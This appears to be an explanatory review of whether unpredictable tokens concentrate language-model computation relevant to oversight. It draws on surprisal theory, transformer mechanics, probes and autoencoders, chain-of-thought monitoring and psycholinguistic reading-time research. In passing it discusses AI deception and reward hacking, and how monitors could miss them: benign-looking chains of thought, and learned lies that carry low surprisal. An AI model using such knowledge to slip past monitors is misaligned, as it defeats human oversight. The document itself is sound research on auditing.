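# Do unpredictable tokens concentrate the computation that matters for AI oversight?

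## What is the hypothesis, and what would it mean for computation to be concentrated?

A large language model is a program that predicts text. It reads and writes text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given the start of a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. To write, it draws one token from those probabilities, adds it to the passage and predicts again. Some tokens, like the second half of a long word, are nearly certain given the text before them, while others are hard to predict.

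People read unpredictable words more slowly than predictable ones, which suggests that language takes more mental processing where it carries more information. The hypothesis is that something similar happens in language models, where the internal processing behind refusals, deception, reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting flaws in the scoring) and hidden decisions is concentrated at tokens to which the model assigned low probability. If so, the people and programs that oversee AI systems could study a small share of a transcript closely and skim the rest. This is a conjecture drawn from several literatures. Nobody has established all of it, and some parts could be true while others are false.

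### Surprisal and entropy

The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, in light of everything before it:

s(xₜ) = −ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

A token to which the model gave a probability of 1 has a surprisal of zero. Each halving of the probability adds about 0.69 nats, the unit for natural logarithms, or one bit, the unit for base 2. The probabilities of successive tokens multiply, so their surprisals add. This lets Riccio and Maturo (2026), in *The Depth of a Prediction*, compute a word's surprisal by summing over its tokens.

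Entropy describes the situation before the token is known. It takes every token v in the vocabulary and weights its surprisal by its probability:

H = −Σ p(v) ln p(v)

*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu et al., 2025) stresses that entropy is a property of the distribution a token is sampled from, not of the token itself. The same word can appear twice in a text, sampled from distributions with quite different entropies.

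When a model writes its own text, its average surprisal over many draws equals its entropy. Each token v appears with probability p(v) and has surprisal −ln p(v), so the average is the sum of p(v) × (−ln p(v)), which is the entropy formula. The equality holds only if the model samples from the same distribution used to compute surprisal. Developers often lower the "temperature", a setting that shifts probability towards the likeliest tokens, and average surprisal under the original distribution then falls below its entropy. The equality also fails for text by another author, where average surprisal is the author's own entropy plus a penalty for the mismatch between author and model.

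Surprisal and entropy can differ widely on a single token, even where their averages agree. Suppose a model gives one token a probability of 97% and three others 1% each, then samples one of the three. The surprisal of that token is −ln 0.01, or 4.6 nats. The entropy was only about 0.17 nats, because 97% of the time the model would have written the expected token, which has a surprisal of 0.03 nats. If the model is instead split evenly between two synonyms, "big" and "large", the surprisal and the entropy are both 0.69 nats, whichever word it writes.

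An overseer who ranks positions by surprisal would look at the 1% token first, while one who ranks by entropy would start with the synonyms. Neither number measures whether the choice mattered. The two synonyms lead to the same text, but the 1% token might be a typo or a "not" that reverses the meaning of the sentence.

Wang and colleagues had Qwen3-8B write over a million tokens of reasoning on competition mathematics, and found entropy below 0.01 nats at about half of them and above 0.672 nats at only a fifth. The choice between synonyms would fall just inside that top fifth, while the position that produced the 1% token would fall outside it. Entropy also depends on the source of the text. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, report a median entropy of 0.02 nats when Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct processes its own chat replies (on-policy text, meaning text the model generated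 itself) and 1.74 nats when it processes web pages. A cut-off that selects only a small share of the tokens in a model's own writing would select most of the tokens in a web page that the same model reads.

### How a transformer spends its arithmetic

Nearly all leading language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *Future Lens* (2023) describes this process as a chain of functions, with an embedding step, the layers in order, and a decoder that turns the last layer's vector at the last token into probabilities for the next token. The vector at a given position and layer is called an activation. Each layer adds to the vector at each position using fixed learned weights and attention, which lets a position take in information from earlier positions but not later ones. What the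 model computes at position 50 can therefore influence position 51 but not position 49.

In a standard transformer, this work takes as many arithmetic operations for an easy token as for a hard one at the same position. *AgentTTS* (2025) gives the usual approximation for the number of operations per generated token as 2M + 4LDt, where M is the number of parameters outside the embedding, L the number of layers, D the length of the activation vector and t the number of preceding tokens. The result increases with the number of preceding tokens but doesn't depend on the token's probability. For a model with 7 billion parameters outside the embedding, 32 layers and vectors of length 4,096, the formula gives about 14.5 billion operations after 1,000 tokens and about 19 billion after 10,000.

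Most large language models allocate a fixed amount of computation to every token, according to *Understanding Dynamic Compute Allocation in Recurrent Transformers* (Moosa, Lohit and colleagues, 2026). Engineers have long regarded this as wasteful. *Mixture-of-Depths* (Raposo, Ritter and colleagues, 2024) introduced a transformer that learns which tokens may skip a layer. Some released models also vary their computation by token. According to Meituan's *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025), LongCat-Flash activates between 18.6 and 31.3 billion of its 560 billion parameters depending on the token, because some of the components it can select return their input unchanged. In its first layer, function words, numbers and punctuation marks consistently receive less computation. A smaller related model, introduced in *Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models* (2026), activates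 between 2.9 and 4.5 billion parameters.

So for most models, "more computation at surprising tokens" must refer to how the model uses its arithmetic rather than how much it does. Tokens might differ in how late in the layers the model's prediction keeps changing, how much they affect the text that follows, or how much an overseer can learn from their activations. Any of these is concentrated if a small share of tokens accounts for a disproportionately large share of it. For example, if the most surprising 5% of positions hold half of what an auditor wants to find, reading them is ten times as productive as reading positions at random, but if they hold only 5% of it, reading them is no better than random.

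A transformer also does the same amount of arithmetic at a position where the next token is obvious as at any other. *Which State Should Prediction Read?* (Kim, 2026) points out that each activation is used both to predict the next token and to store context for later positions. The model can still store context when the prediction is easy. This is probably the most basic reason to doubt the hypothesis, since a model could work out something important at a predictable position and use it forty tokens later.

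### Before the token or after it

The phrase "computation at a surprising token" could refer to either of two positions, because a transformer predicts a token one position before it reads it. *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift* (Lys, Gripon and colleagues, 2026) describes how the activation at position i starts out as the embedding of token i, and training pushes it towards a prediction of token i+1. For a surprising token xₜ, the model computes the distribution that gives xₜ a low probability at position t−1, then reads xₜ and responds to it at position t.

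The model finishes computing the activations at t−1 before the token is drawn, so in the example with the 1% token, those activations are the same whether the draw produces that token or the one with 97%. Any association between surprisal and the activations at t−1 must therefore come from the shape of the distribution, which entropy already partly describes. The model can react to the drawn token only from position t onwards.

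G. and Lindsey distinguish the surprise of the incoming token from the entropy of the model's prediction for the next one. They sorted activations from a middle layer by each measure and found an orderly internal representation of both. Pushing the activations along the direction for high incoming surprise made the model's next prediction more uncertain, whereas pushing them along the direction for entropy made only a marginal difference. After reading an unexpected token, the model appears to register that it was unexpected and change its behaviour as a result.

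Published notation does not always make clear which position a surprisal score refers to. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) is the closest direct test of surprisal as a guide for auditors. It defines surprisal as −log pₜ(xₜ), where pₜ is the distribution over the next token at position t and xₜ is the token observed at t. Taken literally, the two do not match, because pₜ is a distribution over the token after xₜ. One index has to shift by a step, and the choice determines whether a high score points to the activation before the surprising token or the one after it. The paper describes surprisal as high where "the observed token was improbable", which suggests the one after. On that reading, entropy at the same position measures uncertainty about the following token, so the surprisal and entropy in one row of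 data concern different tokens.

What an activation represents also depends on its layer. Lys and colleagues decoded the activations of Gemma-2-2B layer by layer over 1,000 Wikipedia passages. In the early layers, the activation at a position mostly resembled the token the model had just read. In the last layers, it mostly resembled the token the model was about to predict. The switch came around layer 17 of 26, but the depth varied between tokens. An auditor examining an activation would therefore see mainly the token just read or the predicted one, depending on whether the layer came before or after the switch.

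### Reading activations and reading the chain of thought

The hypothesis matters to two kinds of oversight. One examines the model's activations. The most common tool for this is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from the activation vector, such as whether a statement is a lie. A linear probe multiplies each number in the vector by a learned weight and adds the results to get a score. Its success shows that the information is present in a form simple enough to extract, but not that the model uses it. For example, the entropy representation that G. and Lindsey found was easy to decode, but steering along it did very little.

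Probes take so little compute that an auditor can run them at every position, but newer tools take too much for that. Torrielli and colleagues use natural language autoencoders, in which a second model writes a paragraph of about 130 tokens describing a single activation. Describing every position in a transcript of 264 positions, the median length in one of their datasets, would take about 34,000 tokens. An auditor using such a tool has a position budget, a limited share of positions to examine, and needs a rule for choosing them.

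Researchers usually grade such a rule, and probes as well, by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Suppose two deceptive positions score 0.9 and 0.4, and three honest ones score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The deceptive position scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. A score that carries no information has an AUROC of 0.5. An AUROC well below 0.5 means the score is informative but tends to rank negative cases above positive ones, so an auditor can use it by reversing the order. Because AUROC averages over all pairs, it is a poor measure of accuracy at the very top of a ranking, where an auditor with a small budget will do all their reading.

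The other kind of oversight reads text. Many current models write a chain of thought, which is reasoning that comes before the answer or action. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) describe a monitor as an automated system that reads this reasoning and flags suspicious or potentially harmful interactions. Their case for monitoring starts from the model's architecture, in which information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, even when attention carries it to later positions. The model can return a late layer's result to the early layers only by writing a token and reading it back in, so long chains of serial reasoning must pass through the written text. Shorter reasoning can stay in the activations, and Korbak and colleagues warn that a chain of thought can look benign while the incriminating reasoning remains there.

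A monitor of this kind receives the text, but receives the token probabilities only if the developer provides them. Concentrating effort would mean having a stronger model or a person give certain passages a second reading. It could also mean resampling, which is generating many continuations from one point in the text to see how much that point affects the outcome.

### Four claims that can fail separately

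Stated loosely, the hypothesis sounds like one idea. It contains at least four:

1. Models revise their predictions through more layers at unpredictable tokens than at predictable ones.
2. Unpredictable tokens steer the outcome, so that a different token there would have led somewhere else.
3. Information about refusal, deception, reward hacking or hidden decisions is readable at those tokens, in the activations or in the text.
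4. Surprisal finds that information better than cheaper cues do.

The claim about layers concerns how a prediction changes as it passes through the model, which researchers can track by decoding a provisional prediction after every layer. Riccio and Maturo summarise this by a word's resolution depth, the average depth at which its surprisal changes, weighted by the size of each change. It runs from 0 at the bottom of the network to 1 at the top. Suppose two words in a four-layer network both start at 10 nats of surprisal and end at 3. If the first falls to 4 in the first layer and to 3 in the second, its resolution depth is 0.16. If the second stays at 10 through the first layer and then falls to 9, 8 and 3, its depth is 0.77. Because words with the same final surprisal can have different resolution depths, any link between how surprising a word is and how late the model settles on it has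 to be measured.

Steering is a token's effect on the text that follows. Wang and colleagues call high-entropy tokens "forks" in the reasoning, but in a stricter sense a token is a fork only if replacing it with a likely alternative would change the outcome. Uncertainty alone doesn't make a token a fork, because a model can be unsure which of two synonyms to use when both lead to the same outcome. A model might also use many layers on a rare surname that doesn't affect anything else.

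The readability claim could be false even if the claims about layers and steering are both true, because the tokens that steer a mathematical proof may not be the ones that reveal a lie. Surprisal also measures how improbable a token is to the model that assigns the probabilities. A model that has thoroughly learned to deceive in some situation will give the deceptive words a high probability there, so its lies would be among its least surprising tokens. The hypothesis fits better where misbehaviour is rare, such as a response sampled 1% of the time, or where the model has competing tendencies.

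The comparison with cues that take less computation matters most to an auditor, and surprisal could fail it even if the rest of the hypothesis holds. Torrielli and colleagues compare surprisal and other internal signals with chat structure: who is speaking, where a message begins and ends, and how far along a token is. All of that is known without running the model. Computing surprisal requires running the model over the transcript, unless the model has just written the text and the developer kept the probabilities. If deception tends to show in the same part of every conversation, a rule that selects that part will find it without running the model. Surprisal would then add something only if it distinguished between positions within the same message.

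## What do reading times show about surprisal and mental effort?

The hypothesis starts from experiments in psycholinguistics, the study of how people produce and understand language. Researchers measure how long readers spend on each word, either by tracking their eyes with a camera or by having them press a button to reveal each word, a method called self-paced reading. They treat extra time on a word as a sign of extra mental effort. Surprisal theory, a leading explanation, predicts that this extra time rises in proportion to the word's surprisal.

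### Surprisal as a change in belief

Hale, in *A Probabilistic Earley Parser as a Psycholinguistic Model* (2001), proposed that the work of reading is ruling out grammatical analyses. The start of a sentence fits many analyses, and each new word eliminates some of them. A word should be harder to read when the analyses it eliminates had a higher total probability.

Hale tested the idea on "the horse raced past the barn fell", a garden-path sentence, which leads readers to an analysis that a later word rules out. Most people take "raced" as the main verb and get stuck at "fell", although the sentence is grammatical if it means that the horse someone raced past the barn fell. Hale gave a parsing program a small grammar, with probabilities estimated partly from newspaper text, and had it track every possible analysis at once. No word before "fell" had a surprisal above 1 bit. At "fell", every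 analysis with "raced" as the main verb failed, and surprisal rose to 5.9 bits.

Levy (2007), in *Expectation-based syntactic comprehension*, reached the same measure from a different starting point. Suppose that after k words a reader has a probability Pₖ(T) for every complete structure T, meaning a whole sentence together with its grammatical analysis. Levy stipulates that the difficulty of the next word is the amount by which it changes these probabilities. The yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

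D(Pₖ₊₁ ‖ Pₖ) = Σ Pₖ₊₁(T) ln [Pₖ₊₁(T) / Pₖ(T)]

The next word, w, eliminates every structure that has a different word in that place. Before w arrived, the surviving structures together had probability Pₖ(w), because w comes next exactly when one of them is correct. Their total must now be 1, so the reader divides each one's probability by Pₖ(w). Every survivor therefore grows by the same factor, 1/Pₖ(w), and the logarithm in the formula is −ln Pₖ(w) for all of them. That constant comes out of the sum, and the probabilities left inside add up to 1:

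D(Pₖ₊₁ ‖ Pₖ) = −ln Pₖ(w)

The right-hand side is the surprisal of w. For example, suppose four sentences are still possible, with probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%, and the next word fits only the last two. The word had a probability of 20%, so its surprisal is −ln 0.2, or 1.61 nats. The probabilities of the last two sentences increase fivefold, from 15% and 5% to 75% and 25%, so the divergence is 0.75 × ln 5 + 0.25 × ln 5, which is also 1.61 nats.

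The proof requires each structure to contain the exact words of the sentence, and any context outside the sentence that affects the reader's expectations to stay fixed while the reader processes the word. If that context changes at the same time, the probabilities of the remaining structures may no longer all grow by the same factor.

The requirement about exact words matters because the change in a reader's beliefs about meaning alone can be no larger than the surprisal, and it can be much smaller. Suppose "big" and "large" were equally likely and would have meant the same thing. Reading "large" then has a surprisal of 0.69 nats but doesn't change the reader's beliefs about what the writer means. A typo that the reader mentally corrects also has surprisal without changing those beliefs.

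Levy's theory also implies that grammar, meaning and context affect a word's difficulty only through its probability, which Levy calls a "causal bottleneck". Two models of the reader that assign the same probabilities to words therefore predict the same reading times, however different their internal workings.

### How much readers slow down

Testing the theory requires accurate probabilities for very unlikely words. Psychologists traditionally used the cloze task, in which people guess the next word, and took the share who guessed a word as its probability. This works poorly below about 5 or 10%, and it cannot distinguish a one-in-a-thousand word from a one-in-a-million word, because hardly anyone guesses either. In *The effect of word predictability on reading time is logarithmic*, Smith and Levy (2013) instead took probabilities from a statistical model of three-word sequences trained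 on the British National Corpus. They applied it to eye-tracking records of 10 people, who each read 51,502 words of newspaper text, and to self-paced reading by 35 students. They controlled for each word's length and overall frequency.

Reading time rose linearly with surprisal, by about 3.75 milliseconds per bit, from near-certain words down to one-in-a-million words. A word with a probability of 1% therefore takes about 25 milliseconds longer to read than a certain one, and a one-in-a-million word takes about 50 milliseconds longer still. The cloze task would hide the difference between these two unlikely words because few people would guess either.

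Some or all of the delay came after the surprising word. In the eye-tracking data, it began on that word and continued onto the next. In self-paced reading, it began only on the next word and lasted for two more. The total delay was nearly identical in both. So even in people, the work a surprising word causes can happen a few words later.

*Testing the Predictions of Surprisal Theory in 11 Languages* (Wilcox, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) extended the test beyond English. It used eye-tracking data from 29 to 54 native speakers of each language, who read translations of the same 12 encyclopedia-style articles. The languages came from five families and included Finnish, Hebrew, Korean and Turkish. Surprisal improved predictions of reading time in all 11, and the slope in each was between 2 and 4 milliseconds per bit. That range includes Smith and Levy's figure for English, even though the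 languages differ widely in grammar.

The effect is consistent but not large. A reader's eyes typically rest on a word for 200 to 250 milliseconds. At 3.75 milliseconds per bit, a one-in-a-million word adds about 75 milliseconds, or roughly a third. Human reading time is therefore only mildly concentrated at surprising words. If most of a language model's important processing happened at a few surprising tokens, it would be much more concentrated than human reading time is.

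### Is the effect really logarithmic?

Researchers have argued for years over whether reading time follows a word's surprisal or its plain probability. The dispute matters because the two imply different kinds of mental work. If readers guess the next word and lose a fixed amount of time whenever they guess wrong, average reading time should fall in a straight line as probability rises. Very unlikely words would all take about equally long, since readers almost never guess any of them. If the extra time instead comes from revising beliefs, the ratio between probabilities should matter. *Prediction in reading*, a review of this research, gives the example that a change in probability from 0.05 to 0.1 should then have the same effect as a change from 0.5 to 1.

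Brothers and Kuperberg (2021), in *Word predictability effects are linear, not logarithmic*, presented the best evidence that reading times track a word's probability rather than its surprisal. They ran a large self-paced reading study and wrote the sentences themselves, which gave them tighter control than newspaper text allows.

Shain, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time*, responded with six English datasets and over 2.2 million data points. They fitted a neural network that could learn a curve of any shape, including effects that arrive late, and compared it with versions restricted to particular shapes, using data held back from the fitting. Reading time kept rising after surprisal passed about 4 nats (a probability of roughly 2%), where the guessing account predicts that it should barely change. A straight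 line in surprisal predicted reading time better than a straight line in probability or curves that bent up or down, and the unrestricted network did no better.

Shain and colleagues also reanalysed Brothers and Kuperberg's data using probabilities from the language model GPT-2, and again the logarithmic curve fitted better. That left open whether the original result came from the sentences or from how the researchers had measured probability. Buggy, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Predictability Effects in Natural Reading are Logarithmic*, then tracked the eye movements of new readers on the same sentences. They found a clear logarithmic effect, including on how long readers first looked at a word. Natural text and controlled sentences now both support the logarithmic curve, so the case for plain probability is weak.

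Researchers also disagree, on a smaller point, about whether the line curves upward, meaning that very surprising words take even longer to read than a straight line would predict. An upward curve would give writers and speakers a reason to spread information evenly, as the uniform information density hypothesis proposes. Shain and colleagues did find a curve when they took surprisal from GPT-J and GPT-3, which are larger than GPT-2, but they distrust it for two reasons. Those models predicted reading times less well overall than GPT-2 did, and GPT-3's training data may have included the test passages, which would have lowered its surprisal for the rarest words and bent the line artificially.

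A perfectly logarithmic curve would not prove that readers update beliefs in the way Levy describes, because Smith and Levy show that a much simpler process can also produce one. Suppose a reader processes a word in k small fragments, and the time for each fragment depends on its probability. The fragments' probabilities multiply to give the word's probability, while their times add. Suppose also that the fragments are equally probable, and that a fragment with probability p takes 1 − p units of time, as in the guessing account. With one fragment, a one-in-a-thousand word and a one-in-a-million word both take about 1 unit. With 100 fragments, they take 6.7 and 12.9 units, which is close to the two-to-one ratio of their surprisals. With enough fragments, almost any rule for fragment times makes word times logarithmic. Models of how people recognise words by sight also predict a logarithm.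 Reading times therefore show how much longer readers spend on less probable words, but they are much weaker evidence about what the mind is doing in that time.

### Effort before the word arrives

Readers can react to a surprising word only after seeing it, but they also prepare for words in advance. Pimentel, Meister and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effect of Anticipation on Reading Times*, point out that people need about 125 milliseconds to plan an eye movement, and that signals take another 50 to travel from eye to brain. A word's surprisal can therefore hardly affect the first 175 milliseconds spent on it. Readers may decide some of that time before they see the word, based on how uncertain they are about what it will be. Entropy measures this uncertainty.

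They tested this on two self-paced and two eye-tracking datasets, using GPT-2's probabilities. Adding the entropy at a word to a model that already included its surprisal improved predictions in three of the four datasets. A variant called Rényi entropy, with its parameter set to one half, did better still:

H½ = 2 ln Σ √p(v)

The square root gives more weight to unlikely words, so Rényi entropy comes closer than ordinary entropy to counting the plausible continuations. A distribution that gives one word 97% and three others 1% each has an ordinary entropy of 0.17 nats but a Rényi entropy of 0.50. An even choice between two synonyms scores 0.69 on both. Replacing surprisal with Rényi entropy improved predictions of reading times in two datasets and made them worse in one.

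Much of this came from skipping. Readers often skip a word without looking at it directly, and they must decide to do so before they have fully identified it. In the larger eye-tracking dataset, entropy predicted which words readers skipped, and adding surprisal did not improve the prediction. Once Pimentel and colleagues removed skipped words, entropy predicted reading time no better than surprisal did, though adding it to surprisal still improved predictions in that dataset. Beyond skipping, they found no solid evidence that readers decide in advance how long to spend on each word and make up the time later when they allow too little.

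Wilcox and colleagues also found a weak effect of entropy when they combined all 11 languages. In most languages, replacing surprisal with entropy made predictions of reading times worse. Human effort thus depends partly on uncertainty before the word, but more on the word itself. In a transformer, the first part corresponds to the position that predicts a token, and the second to the position that takes it as input.

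### What surprisal misses

The theory fits worst on garden-path sentences, the kind that inspired it. Hale also tested a much larger grammar, with 532 rules for noun phrases, on "the banker told about the buy-back resigned". Readers tend to take "told" as the main verb until they reach "resigned", which had a surprisal of 12.9 bits. But the ordinary nouns "banker" and "buy-back" had 11.9 bits each. At 4 milliseconds per bit, readers should spend only 4 milliseconds longer on "resigned" than on "banker", even though "resigned" is the word that confuses them.

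One likely reason is that people, unlike Hale's parser, do not keep every analysis in mind. A reader who has dropped the correct analysis has to go back and rebuild it, and the word's probability doesn't reflect that extra work. Shain and colleagues list garden paths among the sources of difficulty that experiments have found to be independent of surprisal, and say it is unclear whether the theory can explain them all.

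Memory is another such source. To understand a verb, a reader has to connect it with its subject, which may be many words back. Dependency locality theory predicts that this gets harder with distance. Surprisal theory often predicts that distance makes the verb easier to process, because the words in between can help the reader anticipate it. Levy (2013) describes considerable evidence for both approaches and says researchers do not yet fully understand how to resolve the cases where they conflict.

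Readers also slow down at the ends of clauses and sentences. Psychologists call this wrap-up, and the usual explanation is that readers pause to put together what they have just read. Surprisal doesn't explain the slowdown, because the last word of a sentence can be highly predictable. Large reading-time studies often exclude wrap-up by design. Smith and Levy, for example, left out words next to punctuation, so their curve mostly describes reading within clauses. Wrap-up is the human finding that fits the hypothesis about language models least well, since it suggests that people do important work at points that a ranking by surprisal would put near the bottom.

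In principle, the theory should use the reader's own surprisal, but nobody can observe that, so researchers use a language model's instead. Models that are better at predicting text can be worse at predicting reading times. Shain and colleagues found that the smallest GPT-2 predicted reading times better than GPT-3, which has over 1,000 times as many parameters. In *Reverse-Engineering the Reader*, Kiegeland, Wilcox and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 models to produce surprisals that fit human reading times, and the models became worse at predicting text. The pattern may not hold everywhere. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (Jacobs and Grobol, 2026) cites recent work in which larger models predict eye movements and reading times better. At the least, a model's surprisal and a person's are different quantities, and they can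 diverge as models improve.

Surprisal and mental effort can diverge widely when people reread a text. Gruteke Klein, Meiri and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Surprisal on Reading Times in Information Seeking and Repeated Reading*, tracked the eye movements of 360 people who read ten newspaper articles and then read two of them again. On the second reading, people were still slower at words that would surprise someone new to the text, though the effect was smaller. The researchers then recomputed surprisal with the first reading in the model's context, to match what the readers had seen. The model had in effect memorised the passage, so its surprisal fell to nearly zero and no longer predicted reading times.

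When a model copies a passage from earlier in a conversation, most of the copied tokens will have a surprisal close to zero, whatever the passage says, so ranking tokens by surprisal will put them near the bottom. In people, having seen the words before reduces the effort of reading them but doesn't remove it.

### Objections to the theory and its units

Two papers from 2026 criticise how researchers now use surprisal. In *surprisal is Not a Theory*, Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026) object to treating the probabilities of different language models as interchangeable. Levy's bottleneck encourages this, because it makes a model's inner workings irrelevant as long as its probabilities are right. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues argue that a theory of reading should explain which representations readers build and how, and that this approach leaves that out.

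Their experiments compared three models of similar size: GPT-2, Pythia-160M and RoBERTa. They decoded each model's provisional predictions after every layer and compared them with human guesses at the last word of 3,085 sentences. GPT-2 and Pythia ended with very similar probabilities (correlation 0.92), but Pythia gradually raised the probability of the words people had guessed from layer to layer, while GPT-2's predictions changed sharply at the last layer. The fit to human guesses was also worse for words that few people chose, though this may be partly because rare guesses are hard to count.

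The objection is fair, and it is stronger for language models than for people. A psychologist can use surprisal to predict reading times without knowing how the reader works. But an auditor wants to know what a model is computing, and two models with nearly the same surprisal at a word can do the computation in different layers.

Kiegeland, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Proper Treatment of Units in Surprisal Theory* that language models assign probabilities to tokens, while psychologists measure reading times on words, and that researchers handle this mismatch inconsistently. GPT-2 splits "don't" into "don" and "'t", whereas a standard scheme in linguistics splits it into "do" and "n't". The paper treats tokens as an implementation detail and recommends first choosing the unit that suits the scientific question, then converting the model's probabilities to match.

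This is good advice for a study of human readers, but a transformer's computation is divided by token, with one stack of activations for each. An auditor would still need to decide whether to rank tokens, words or whole sentences, and that choice could change the ranking. For example, a long, unexpected name may have nearly all its surprisal in its first token. Ranking by token would then pick out only the start of the name, even if the model does not identify the person until the end.

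### What could carry over to a transformer

Levy's result holds exactly for language models too, because it is a theorem about probability and does not depend on a human reader. A language model's predictions imply a probability for every complete text. Each token rules out the texts that don't have it in that position, and while the model's weights stay fixed, only the tokens change the probabilities. A token's surprisal therefore equals the size of the change in the model's implied distribution over complete texts.

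This limits how much a predictable token can change the probability of an outcome. Whether a reply ends in a refusal, for example, is a property of the complete text. Suppose the model has a 50% chance of refusing, then writes a token it had given a probability of 99%. The chance of refusal can rise to at most 0.5/0.99, or 50.5%, and fall to no less than 49.5%. A token with a probability of 1% could move it to 0% or 100%. So if the probability of an outcome changes abruptly at one token, that token must have been improbable. An improbable token need not change the outcome, as the synonyms show, and many predictable tokens can still add up to a gradual change.

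The theorem covers only the model's probabilities, not its activations. A model's activations could encode a decision to refuse long before it wrote anything surprising, and that decision would make the later tokens predictable. A large change in the probabilities also doesn't require a lot of processing. In people, the link between such changes and effort is an empirical finding, with time used as the measure of effort.

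A standard transformer has no equivalent of reading time, since its computation at each position is fixed and it cannot slow down on a word or skip it. It does use more computation on words that its vocabulary splits into several tokens, which are often rare words. But the number of tokens depends on spelling, not context, so a name the text has just mentioned takes as many tokens as it did the first time. The human findings about skipping and delays on later words depend on the reader controlling the pace. Within a single token, the nearest counterpart to extra reading time would be a prediction that settles late in the layers.

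A model that writes a chain of thought can take longer, but only by writing more. This spreads the extra work over every token it adds, including the predictable ones.

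## Is information spread evenly in speech and in chains of thought?

Reading times reflect how people take in someone else's words, but a model writing a chain of thought is more like a speaker. According to the uniform information density hypothesis in psycholinguistics, speakers choose wordings that keep surprisal fairly level from one word to the next. If models reasoned in the same way, a spike in surprisal would suggest that something had gone wrong.

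### Why a speaker might avoid spikes

Levy and Jaeger, in *Speakers optimize information density through syntactic reduction*, give two reasons why spreading surprisal evenly might be best. One treats speech as a noisy channel, like a bad telephone line. Such a channel has a capacity, the highest rate at which it can carry information reliably. A speaker who packs too much information into one word risks a misunderstanding, and one who packs in too little wastes time, so the best plan is a steady rate close to the capacity.

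The other reason is the listener's effort. Because surprisals add, a speaker who keeps a sentence's total surprisal fixed can only move it from one word to another. Take two words with 8 bits between them, and let the effort each one requires be the square of its surprisal. If the first word has s bits, the total effort is:

s² + (8 − s)² = 32 + 2(s − 4)²

This total is lowest when s is 4. An even split takes 32 units of effort, while a split of 7 bits and 1 bit takes 50. An even split also takes the least effort for any other power above 1. But if effort is proportional to surprisal, the total is s + (8 − s), which is 8 for every split. If effort grows only slightly faster than surprisal, speakers have little reason to spread information evenly. With a power of 1.1, the even split takes 9.2 units and the uneven one 9.5.

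Levy and Jaeger acknowledged that nobody had yet tested whether effort grows faster than surprisal. Large reading-time studies since then have mostly found that reading time rises linearly with surprisal, so the effort argument now looks weak. The noisy-channel argument doesn't depend on how effort grows with surprisal.

### The optional "that"

English speakers can say "the family you cook for" or "the family that you cook for". In the shorter version, "you" shows that a relative clause has started and is also the clause's first word, so its surprisal is the sum of the two. If the start of the clause accounts for 3 bits and the choice of "you" for 2, "you" carries 5 bits. Adding "that" moves about 3 of those bits to "that". Speakers who prefer even surprisal should therefore say "that" more often when a relative clause is hard to predict.

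Levy and Jaeger tested this on 3,452 relative clauses from Switchboard, a collection of American telephone conversations. They deleted every optional "that" from the transcripts and estimated word probabilities from what remained, so that the speaker's choice could not affect the estimates. Speakers had said "that" more often where the next word would have been surprising without it. In a second test, Levy and Jaeger estimated how likely a relative clause was from the preceding words and grammar. These estimates still helped predict the speaker's choice after they controlled for the clause's length, the speed of speech and nearby hesitations, among other things.

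Speakers also adjust their pronunciation. *The Relationship Between Surprisal and Prosodic Prominence in Conversation Reflects Intelligibility‐Oriented Pressures* found that people say the same common word for longer and at a higher pitch when it is more surprising. The longer pronunciation spreads the word's information over more time.

These findings show that speakers smooth out some peaks in information, which is less than the hypothesis claims. Another possible explanation is that speakers say "that" to give themselves time to plan the rest of the sentence, rather than to help the listener. Levy and Jaeger leave open which explanation is right, and research on hesitation gives some support to the one based on planning.

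### Speakers pause before the surprising word

In 1954 the linguist Floyd Lounsbury proposed that speakers hesitate before words that are unlikely in context, but he considered the probabilities impossible to calculate. Psychologists later estimated them with the cloze task, in which people guess missing words from their context. In *Contextual Probability and Word Frequency as Determinants of Pauses and Errors*, Beattie and Butterworth (1979) used estimates of this kind for 253 content words (mostly nouns, verbs and adjectives) from three speakers. The speakers paused or said something like "um" before 28% of the words that judges rarely guessed, and before 16% of the others. Unpredictable words also tend to be uncommon, which could explain the difference, but it remained (30% against 15%) when Beattie and Butterworth left out the most common words.

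That sample contained only 53 hesitations, and a later critique, *Lexical access in talk*, argues that the study's statistical faults and restriction to content words undermine its result. But larger studies support it. Dammalapati, Rajkumar and colleagues, in *Effects of Duration, Locality, and Surprisal in Speech Disfluency Prediction*, compared 12,050 cases of "uh" and "um" in Switchboard with as many fluent words. The word after a hesitation tended to be more surprising than usual, while the word before it tended to be less surprising and drawn out. Dammalapati and colleagues conclude that speakers use easy, predictable points to plan for difficult words ahead.

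Any single hesitation is only weakly linked to unpredictability. Sen (2020), in *Speech Disfluencies occur at Higher Perplexities*, used GPT-2 to score 10,000 utterances that contained a hesitation, repetition or correction. The score was perplexity, a measure of how improbable the whole sentence was up to each word. Only 22% of these interruptions came directly before the highest score. Including those before the second-highest score or within one word of the highest raises the share to 51%. In five-word sentences, about 30% came directly before the highest score, against 25% by chance.

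Brain imaging also suggests that speakers build much of a phrase's grammatical structure early. Giglio, Ostarek and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging neural dynamics for syntactic structure building in naturalistic speaking and listening*, analysed scans of 16 people retelling a television episode and 36 others listening to one of the retellings. Activity in the brain's language areas rose as phrases opened for speakers, but as phrases closed for listeners. Speakers also paused longer before words that opened more grammatical structure. Upadhye and Futrell, in *Examining Future Context Predictability Effects in Word-form Variation and Word Choice*, found that people say a word faster when it fits well with the words they are about to say. They link this to planning, since a speaker who already has "an apology for her mistake" in mind can easily choose "offered".

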